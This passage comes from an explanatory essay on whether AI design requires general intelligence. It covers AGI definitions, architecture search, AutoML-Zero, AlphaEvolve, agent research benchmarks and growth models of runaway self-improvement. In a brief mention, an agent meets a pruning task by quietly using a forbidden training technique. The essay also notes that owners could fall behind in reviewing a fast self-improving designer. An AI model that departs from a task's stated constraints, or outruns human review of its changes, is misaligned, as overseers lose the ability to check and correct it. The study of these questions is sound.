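- Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, propose a scale from Google DeepMind. It grades systems by performance, generality and autonomy, and focuses on what a system can do instead of how it does it.
- Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties, drawn from research on human cognition. They want to compare AI systems on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
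- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt a standard psychological theory of human abilities, with ten areas that each count for 10% of the score.

None of these was written as a specification for an AI designer, so the matches with the design loop are approximate:

| Part of the designer's work | AERA | Google DeepMind | Hendrycks and colleagues |
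|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the task | Goals and constraints (R1) | Language comprehension | Reading comprehension |
| Propose a design | Planning (R5), abstraction (R9) | Planning, problem solving | Planning, induction |
| Build it | Learning new skills (R4) | Code generation | Mathematics and writing, but no programming |
| Assess the product | Modelling the environment (R4) | Reasoning, problem solving | Induction |
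| Assess itself | Self-model (R7) | Metacognition | No direct match |
| Accept or reject | Handling uncertainty (R8) | Reasoning | Deduction, probability |
| Write back | Continual learning (R4) | Learning, memory | Long-term memory storage |
| Work without engineers | Long-term operation (R2) | The autonomy scale of Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues | Not included |
| Take on new kinds of task | Task independence (R3) | Generality; all ten faculties | All ten areas |

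The accounts differ most on self-assessment. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition among their ten faculties and define it as knowing about one's own cognitive processes and being able to monitor and control them. Hendrycks and colleagues have no such category, and the nearest abilities on their list are avoiding made-up answers and working out an unstated rule from feedback. A system could therefore score 100% on their list without anyone testing its metacognition directly.

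*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also leaves out autonomous agency. A system could therefore count as an AGI while doing only what people prompt it to do, whereas an AI designer that rewrites itself has to keep working for weeks.

Their treatment of memory is another problem. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% overall but 0% on storing new long-term memories. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the areas equally, since a system could earn 9 points for speed even if it couldn't retain anything new. He doubts that such a system could be generally intelligent, and describes external retrieval as a way to "fake persistence".

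A file of past results may be all the memory a designer needs, though. The early-stopping routine works just as well next month if it is stored in the scaffold as if the language model remembered it. Burnell and colleagues would test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, and accept that its intelligence depends partly on the software around the model. By that standard, a scaffold can supply an ability the model lacks, so a designer could pass a test of lasting memory that its model alone would fail.

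### Does design itself require general intelligence?

Hein and Condat (2018), in *Can Machines Design?*, start from design instead of a list of abilities. They ask what it would take for a machine to create new things across a wide range of fields, from poems to spacecraft. They draw on a distinction from creativity research between exploratory creativity, which searches a space of ideas under fixed rules, and transformational creativity, which changes the rules and so opens up a different space.

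The crop-disease designer is exploring when it picks among its 120 image classifiers. Adding the sequence-reading layer for potato blight changes the space itself.

Hein and Condat combine both kinds of creativity in what they call a design Gödel machine. One part produces designs by following rules about which designs are allowed and a sequence of steps, such as breaking a system into components and checking each one. The other part works like the proof searcher in Schmidhuber's machine and replaces these rules and steps only when it can prove that new ones would earn more reward.

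Hein and Condat consider self-modification a key characteristic of a "general designing machine". That is plausible, since no one could write the right rules for designing poems, spacecraft and everything else in advance. But their machine needs very broad abilities more or less by definition, because it has to be able to design anything. This doesn't imply that designing leaf classifiers takes general intelligence.

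A program can change its own rules of invention without being generally intelligent. Hein and Condat's review of earlier work found that existing programs could already produce this "transformational creativity", but only in narrow fields such as art, jokes or poetry. They also report the view of Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, that any generally intelligent system would necessarily be creative. This doesn't imply that any sufficiently creative designer would be generally intelligent, which is the claim the worry about AI designers depends on.

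The design Gödel machine is also only a proposal. Hein and Condat do not implement it, and they expect it to share the original Gödel machine's limits, including the enormous amount of computation needed for realistic problems.

### How much does the overlap prove?

Bieger and Thórisson derive their requirements for general AI from air traffic control, because an AI able to learn anything a person can would also have to be able to learn this job. Their requirements include learning new tasks without losing old ones and calling a human when confidence is low. They describe the list as a minimal set that isn't necessarily sufficient or complete.

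Some of their requirements may not be necessary for general AI. For example, they want controllers to be able to switch off each task the system has learned. This is a requirement for safely introducing AI into a particular job, such as work in a control tower, but general AI could exist without it. People are generally intelligent, even though nobody can switch off a person's ability to read maps.

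Abilities also come in degrees. A designer has a self-model if it keeps a table of how often each of its tools fails. It would also have one if it could explain why its language model prefers some designs to others, which is much harder. Thórisson and colleagues suggest that it may be wrong to call features of self-programming, such as learning new things about one's goals and actions, "necessary" for AGI, and that these features make a system more general to varying degrees. Later in the same discussion they still call self-modelling a prerequisite, but the same caution should apply to it, because a designer and a general AI can both have self-models and differ greatly in ability.

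The lists deserve some suspicion. Bieger and Thórisson say that most sets of requirements for general AI rest on researchers' intuitions. Some also come from people presenting an architecture that meets them. Nivel and colleagues set out their nine requirements as the basis for AERA. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, define general intelligence as "Work on Command", the ability to respond at any time to a change in the task or surroundings. They argue that a trained neural network with fixed weights can't do this, then present a system they designed to do it. Steunebrink and Nivel had also worked on AERA.

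Their account is especially close to automated AI design. They want to "automate automation", so that a factory's control system can reconfigure itself for a new product without data scientists retraining it. If general intelligence means this ability, an AI designer resembles it by definition, so the resemblance is little evidence about whether the designer could do anything else.

Burnell and colleagues' framework is better evidence for a real overlap. They took metacognition from research on people and avoided requiring any particular architecture. But they present their ten faculties as a hypothesis about what a highly general and capable system needs, and say that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for AI. They also call for experiments on how each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

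### What a designer may lack

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists problems that researchers would have to solve before any credible claim of general AI. Metacognition is one of them, which supports the overlap. Several others matter much less to a designer with a limited job:

- Learning from little experience. A general AI should learn a task from about as much experience as a person needs, while current systems usually need several orders of magnitude more. The crop-disease designer can make up for this with thousands of photographs and training runs.
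- Keeping old knowledge. Neural networks trained on one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones. The designer can store its coffee and cassava classifiers in separate files, so that training one never damages the other.
- Working out what people want. Instructions are often vague, and a general AI has to infer the goal behind them. A designer can leave this to the agricultural service if the service writes a precise specification.

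The designer can also work more slowly than AERA. It can spend a week on a classifier, while AERA has to plan, learn and act at the same time to keep up with a conversation or a power grid. The designer doesn't need many of the abilities that Burnell et al. and Hendrycks et al. include, such as judging music or responding well in social situations.

If others set the goal, however, the designer may work to the wrong requirements. Hein and Condat distinguish verification, which checks that a design meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that they were the right requirements. Suppose the service asks for the most accurate classifier under three megabytes, but farmers mainly need to know whether to spray this week. The classifier could pass every test and still be useless to them.

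An automated designer could build the abilities it lacks, which is a stronger argument that it is close to general AI than any list of shared abilities. If it can't understand speech, it could train a speech recogniser, test it on recordings with known transcripts, and add it to its own scaffold. Whether it could do this for every missing ability depends partly on having a good test for each. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Until someone fills those gaps, a designer would have trouble telling whether it had succeeded in giving itself these abilities.

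## Can AI be designed automatically without general intelligence?

Programs without general intelligence have designed neural networks since at least 1989, when Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to propose them. Such programs try many designs, score each one and keep the best, but they never rewrite themselves. They work well when people have supplied a scoring method and a limited set of possible designs. Even agents built on very capable language models have done badly at AI research that has no ready scoring method.

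### Neural architecture search

A network's architecture is its layout: how many layers it has, what each layer does and how they connect. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide the automated search for architectures into three parts:

- The search space is the set of architectures that the program could find.
- The search strategy decides which one to try next.
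- Performance estimation predicts how well an architecture would do on new data. The simplest way is to train it and test it.

Suppose the cassava classifier must have ten layers, and each layer can be one of five types. That gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, architectures. Training each for an hour would take one machine more than 1,000 years.

Zoph and Le brought this kind of search into the mainstream in 2017. One network generated the description of an architecture piece by piece. The system trained and tested that architecture, then used the result as a reward to train the first network to generate better descriptions. The search took 800 graphics processors three to four weeks. The first network learned during the search, but a fixed procedure trained it, and it never worked on its own design.

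Later programs needed much less computing. Many search only for a small block of layers and stack copies of it, which made a follow-up by Zoph and colleagues about seven times faster. Others predict a network's final score from the start of its training run. The crop-disease designer's early-stopping routine uses the same idea, which a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), also covers.

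The search strategies contributed surprisingly little. Elsken and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, architectures picked at random had error rates of about 4%, compared with about 3.5% for those found by evolution and reinforcement learning. Most of the credit therefore belongs to the people who filled the search space with good designs, but the program can't find a building block that they left out.

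### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of that human knowledge. Their program searches for whole learning algorithms built from 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. They excluded derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

Each candidate is a short program with three functions: Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn uses the correct answer to update the memory. To score a candidate, the system alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on new ones. It does this for several tasks and takes the median result.

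The search starts with a population of empty programs and repeats one cycle:

1. Pick a few programs at random and copy the best of them.
2. Change the copy at random, for example by inserting an instruction or rewriting a whole function.
3. Add the copy to the population and delete the oldest program.

Even for a trivial task, good programs in this space can be as rare as one in 10¹², so choosing programs at random is impractical. Evolution, which tested thousands of programs per second on each processor core, found two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. On tasks made from CIFAR-10, it then found algorithms that did better than those networks. They contained techniques that researchers already used, such as averaging a network's weights during training. When training data was scarce, evolution found something like dropout, which disrupts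 a network at random during training to keep it from memorising the examples.

People still supplied the operations, the division into three functions, the tasks and their correct answers, and the rules for scoring and selection. Real and colleagues mention early programs meant to improve themselves, including Lenat's, and say that they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement".

This is the clearest evidence that inventing a learning method doesn't require general intelligence, since random edits and selection involve no understanding. But the scale was tiny, with tasks that only required telling two kinds of small image apart, and the best-known techniques the search found were rediscoveries.

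### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) replaces random edits with a language model's suggestions. The system puts promising programs from a database into a prompt. Two Gemini models, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for better ideas, then propose changes to the code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones go into the database for later rounds.

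The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive works in a similar way, but it stores versions of the agent that does the editing, whereas AlphaEvolve edits a separate program. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), the discovery relies on the language model's existing abilities, with no training on the problem.

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added results from the company's customers. These are the reported savings that bear most directly on AI and computing:

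| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported result | Year of report |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | 2025 |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Routine 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter | 2025 |
| FlashAttention, a routine in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory | Two days of work instead of months | 2026 |
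| A large model at Klarna, a payments company | Trains twice as fast | 2026 |
| Schrödinger's models of the forces between atoms | Train and run about four times as fast | 2026 |

All of these figures come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve and had good reason to pick the best ones. Still, they describe working systems, and 0.7% of Google's total is a large amount of computing power.

The Gemini result is the most relevant to a runaway because AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini. AlphaEvolve made one training routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the routine takes up about 5% of training time, so even eliminating it would save only about 5%. Faster training also produces the same Gemini, which is no better at finding the next saving.

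### What people still supply

AlphaEvolve's users don't have to list the possible designs, but they do have to define what counts as a good one. The user typically provides the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the programmer also has to write expert instructions and a piece of starting code.

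Setting up a problem for an automated system can be quick or very slow. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. These findings are compatible because a first run is easy to start, but its results may reveal that the score rewarded the wrong thing.

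Other researchers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is open source, can run on models whose weights anyone can download, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. According to the review of earlier work in *DeltaEvolve* (2026), ThetaEvolve explores training a smaller language model by reinforcement learning as part of the method. This brings it closer to the self-modifying systems, because part of the designer changes as well as the designs. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced AlphaEvolve's general release in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

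### Does the language model make the designer general?

Someone who believes that AI design needs general intelligence could accept all these results and reply that AlphaEvolve works only because it uses Gemini, a broadly capable model that can also summarise a contract or explain thermodynamics. On this view, AlphaEvolve is just a nearly general system inside a narrow loop.

Random edits were enough for AutoML-Zero's two-layer networks, but hardly enough for Google's data centres. In one mathematical project, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive edits to a program, changing its optimiser, its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and several other parts. A random search would be very unlikely to find these edits.

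But the loop uses only part of what Gemini can do. AlphaEvolve needs a component that suggests sensible changes to code, but that component doesn't have to choose its own goals, learn from a week's experience or notice that the user has asked the wrong question. A good test would be to replace Gemini with a model trained only on code and technical papers. If the results held up, Gemini's breadth would be convenient but not necessary. CodeEvolve suggests that the strongest models aren't always necessary, but downloadable models are broad too, so it doesn't show whether a narrow model would be enough.

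For simple tuning, a language model may even be worse than conventional software. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent can change anything in a small training script, including the architecture. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved much like a search over settings, and the agent did worse than two conventional optimisation programs with no built-in knowledge of AI.

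Automated AI design doesn't require general intelligence when designs can be scored reliably and the set of possible designs is manageable. When nobody can list the designs in advance, knowing a lot about programming helps greatly. That knowledge is a large part of what current language models offer, but it falls well short of the ability to learn any task.

### Do agents invent learning methods?

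Chi and colleagues tested whether agents improve how a model learns or only tune the way it is trained. They took ten research projects, each using a different kind of training method. An agent had four hours on one powerful graphics processor to improve each project's code, and could check its ideas against a quick approximate score. The researchers then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with an evaluator the agent never had access to.

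They put all ten projects on one scale, where 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the project's original method and 1 is a perfect result. A submission that beats the original scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original to perfection that it closed)

One project, for example, shrinks a language model by deleting some of its weights. Results are measured by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better and would be 1 if it predicted every word with certainty. The original method left a perplexity of 53.4, and the best submissions reached 13.0. The gap to a perplexity of 1 is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the best submissions closed (ln 53.4 − ln 13.0) / ln 53.4, or about 36%, of it and scored 0.42.

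Six AI systems, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. A score of 1 is impossible on some projects because no model could predict every word of ordinary text, so these results are better than they look. More worryingly, 124 attempts scored below the existing method.

A separate language model sorted the changes in 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent changed only how training was run, such as its length, its settings or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, it changed how the model learns, through its loss function, the feedback it gets, the rule for updating its weights or its training data. Those 122 submissions scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the other 141. Without one project where a single change of method brought several perfect scores, the averages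 are 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems were also more likely to change how the model learns, so the comparison can't show that these changes caused the higher scores.

Agents tried to change how the model learns more often when they reasoned for longer. They did so in 8% of submissions at the lowest reasoning effort and 64% at the highest.

The weight-deleting project resembles a job the crop-disease designer might have, fitting a large network onto a cheap phone. One agent's first attempt gave a perplexity of 572, which is far too high. The agent traced this to a step that overwrote the first layer's input, so the deletion routine was reading data from the last layer. It then built a three-stage method that changed how the weights to delete were chosen, trained the layers of the smaller network to imitate the original's, and finally trained the whole smaller network to imitate the original.

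This was excellent engineering, though training a small network to imitate a large one is a well-known technique, and the project was supposed to delete weights in a single pass without any training. The agricultural service wouldn't mind, since it only wants a small, accurate network, but a customer who needed a method that runs in minutes would have reason to complain.

### When there is no score

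AI4AI-Bench still specifies what the agent should improve. A researcher often has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and whether the answer is any good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. An agent couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers knew the subject well enough to grade its work.

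One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble those a model usually handles, which would be useful for the potato-blight program. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and graphics processors for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

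The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

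Criticism didn't help the agents much. Each agent could have a copy of the model review its draft, and in about fifteen rounds the copy never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem, spending all its money in just over two days, but like the earlier agent, it ran experiments that were too weak and contributed nothing new. In a side experiment relevant to self-modification, they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' scaffold using logs of earlier failures. It made sweeping changes based on single cases, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.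 This may be partly because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts and had their own answers to compare them with. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway general intelligence is near. The researchers released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check their interpretation.

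Automated systems have, however, had some success in peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by the automated system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and a main conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, after people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give such acceptances little weight, because developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewing is also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

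These failures show that a broadly capable model can lack research judgement, but not that such judgement requires general intelligence. It might be a fairly narrow skill that developers could train. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic judge of research would allow fast progress through reinforcement learning. Research judgement would then be another task that could be scored. The copy of the model that reviewed each agent's drafts never recommended acceptance. It might already be such a judge, but with only two papers, both bad, we can't distinguish it from a reviewer that rejects everything. One of the outside AI reviewing tools that the agents used did recommend accepting early drafts.

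Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development is open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If most of it is the second kind, systems like AlphaEvolve could do much of it without coming up with good research questions.

### A category between narrow and general

Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* proposes a name for systems that configure themselves without being fully general. In Kriuk's classification, users of a narrow system have to set many of its hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate or the number of layers. An automated system uses another program to tune them, but that program has settings of its own. An adaptive system performs well on a diverse range of tasks without people having to set any hyperparameters. A general system also forms its own goals. Kriuk accepts that no fully adaptive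 system exists yet.

He argues that making language models larger has broadened what they can do without making them adaptive. Someone still has to choose the prompt, the training settings and the documents to look up. A huge language model also can't turn itself into a simple decision tree when a problem suits one better. This last objection is weaker for a model that designs AI, because it can write and train a decision tree and deliver that instead.

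The proposal draws attention to work that people often overlook, such as the months that experts spent steering AlphaEvolve. Its weakness as a definition is how it treats the evaluator. Kriuk's broad list of hyperparameters includes the loss function and the way of testing the system. If an adaptive system has to choose those too, it sets its own criteria for success, which is close to forming its own goals. If it doesn't, people still make the most important choice, and the number of remaining settings is a poor measure of how much the system depends on people.

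His definition also excludes the case that matters most to the agricultural service, a designer that needs no settings but builds only leaf classifiers. Such a designer would be adaptive in the everyday sense but still specialised, so it would not meet the requirement of diverse tasks.

### What each system could do for the service

| The service's request | What could handle it | What people must supply |
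|---|---|---|
| Choose among 120 image classifiers for coffee rust | Neural architecture search, or conventional tuning | The 120 designs and photographs with correct diagnoses |
| Find a simple learning rule for small tables of weather readings | A search like AutoML-Zero's | Basic operations and many similar tasks with known answers |
| Fit a large leaf network onto a cheap phone | AlphaEvolve, or a coding agent | Working code, and a test of size, speed and accuracy in the field |
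| Build a complete potato-blight predictor | A coding agent with a test it can't edit | Past weather, records of outbreaks and a test on later seasons |
| Advise farmers on planting dates | Nothing yet, without close supervision | A measure of good advice, and people to judge the results |
| Decide which farming problem to study next | Agents can suggest ideas | The decision |

None of these systems has to alter itself to do its part. AlphaEvolve could also produce the early-stopping routine if an engineer gave it the designer's search code and a score based on past projects. The engineer would then install the result, and AlphaEvolve itself would not change.

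An agent could write software that recommends planting dates, run the experiments and produce a tidy report within a week. But checking the recommendations may take a whole season, and the agent in the detector study gave up on its ideas in 14 hours.

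## When would self-improvement run away?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intelligence explosion need not follow once machines can design better machines, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Each improvement gives an automated designer more capacity for research but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Self-improvement speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the work needed to find the next improvement.

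### A simple growth model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start with a toy example. One automated AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows.

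Now suppose the three steps take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. They last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

To write this as an equation, let *I* be all the research done so far, and let *A* be the software level, measured by how many automated researchers a fixed set of computers can run. Suppose that

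*A* = *I*ʳ

so that *r* is the number of times software doubles whenever total research doubles. If AI does all the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to *A*. With suitable units,

d*I*/d*t* = *A* = *I*ʳ

To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. The time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is

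2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last but only 0.89 times as long. At *r* = 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling lasts six months, the later ones last this many months:

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 12 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
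| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Because the computers are fixed, a doubling that takes less time also takes fewer machine-hours. So if we measure work in machine-hours and count each doubling as the same amount of improvement, there is recursive gain in Sunehag's sense exactly when *r* is above 1.

### Why the model predicts infinity

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 55 months. This result comes from applying the equation to levels of software at which nobody has any evidence for it, so it isn't a forecast.

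A fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, so there is a best one, and *r* must fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson think this limit could be far above the first fully automated researchers. As evidence, they estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, whereas developers were already using nearly 10²⁶ to train the largest AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues stress that acceleration at one moment doesn't imply that it will continue forever.

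The model makes several other assumptions:

- AI does all the research. If people still do an essential part of it, doubling the software doesn't double the research.
- Ten researchers achieve ten times as much as one. In practice they would duplicate some work, which would bring every row of the table closer to the row for *r* = 1.
- A better version starts work immediately, without months of training.
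- Computing power stays fixed. If companies keep buying computers, acceleration is more likely than the model suggests.

The model helps determine whether progress would speed up or slow down, but progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. This would not be a runaway, because each doubling would take longer than the last, but the owners of such a designer could fall behind in reviewing its changes.

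### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For example, Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which the typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer-science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so *r* is about 4. They warn that this figure is especially uncertain.

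The other estimates that they use come from the research group Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measures the cost of training a system, not of running it |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how much data a system needs, not how much computing |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs didn't use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Mostly doesn't use deep learning |
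| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | Mostly don't use deep learning |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, but even there the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, but the average researcher may have become better or worse over the decade.

They then adjust the estimates upwards. They think *r* could double because better prompts, tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training. New abilities matter as well as lower costs, and might double *r* again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Finally, they reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing fast, while their scenario holds it fixed.

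Each of these adjustments is a matter of judgement and is large enough to move *r* from one side of 1 to the other. The data therefore show only that acceleration is possible, not that it is likely. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that computing power stays fixed once AI can do all AI research and that people don't act to prevent the explosion.

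Full automation could speed up research even if *r* is below 1. A company could use the computing power that trained a leading model to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson guess that this could shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two. But this would be a single jump in speed, and progress would keep accelerating afterwards only if *r* were above 1. The jump might also come late, because the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought.

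### Would research run short of computing power?

AI researchers have to run experiments that take a lot of computing power. If the number of automated researchers grows but the available computing power doesn't, they may end up waiting for each other's experiments to finish.

Suppose the crop-disease designer spends half its time analysing results and half waiting for training runs. If it analysed results a thousand times faster, it would still have to wait for the training runs, so it would finish only about twice as many projects. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one helps little without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Wu and by Ho and Whitfill on the possibility that AI abilities and computing power for experiments are strong complements. If they are, the feedback loop weakens as AI improves.

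Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If the designer finds a way to train networks with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments on the same computers. It could also stop failing runs early, catch bugs before a run starts, or work on scaffolds, which take much less computing power to test. Small experiments can also be informative about large systems. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

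But small experiments may become less useful as AI improves. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that if the best system were the size of an imagined "GPT-12", useful experiments might require something like a "GPT-10". More efficient training would then help less, because the experiments would keep growing. We can't tell from historical data whether this will happen, since the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. It would help to know whether past advances, such as the network design behind today's language models, depended on faster computers.

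Training time could also slow the loop, because the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. However many runs there are, together they will take less than 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months. But each run gets shorter only if the designer uses some of its efficiency gains to train faster instead of to train a better model, so progress accelerates less than it otherwise would.

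In a later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that only software improves. They added two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research help others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation, they automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

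That condition matters a lot, because sceptics argue that some tasks will be very hard to automate. Assuming that AI will soon take over the remaining tasks settles much of the dispute in advance. The simulation does show that we can't safely assume computing power will stay fixed over several years, since a company whose designer is making good progress could raise money for more computers.

### How strong is the loop today?

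Cunningham and colleagues build a model that covers the period before AI does all the research. They measure feedback by elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Their basic condition for acceleration, with computing power and human labour held fixed, is

*a* + *bc* > 1

Here *a* measures how existing progress directly affects further progress, and it is low when ideas are getting harder to find. The other two terms describe the loop through AI. *c* measures how strongly better algorithms improve AI's abilities, and *b* measures how strongly better abilities speed up the search for algorithms.

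For example, if *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the total is 0.7, so progress would gradually slow without more people or computers. If agents then took over so much of the research that *b* doubled to 1.6, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate. The simple growth model is a special case in which the total is 2 − 1/*r*, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is.

To estimate the real values, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many benchmarks into one score. They find that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents launched. On these figures, AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and computers.

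The estimate is rough and relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. In a July research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues find a lot of evidence that the 9% figure has risen recently, so the loop could pass the threshold as agents learn to do more of the research, without any dramatic invention.

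A measured speedup in AI progress isn't enough to show that the loop has passed the threshold, because adding people and computers also speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

### When the reachable changes stay fixed

The growth models treat software as a quantity that can keep doubling. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) instead considers which changes a self-improving system can make. It argues that improvement must level off if that set of changes stays fixed, and can run away only if the set keeps growing. The paper calls this the stationarity dichotomy.

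Their proof is short. Let *V* be the quality of the system's work, and suppose that no change it can reach will raise *V* above a ceiling *B*. If round *t* adds a gain of ηₜ, all the gains together must satisfy

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ *B* − (starting quality)

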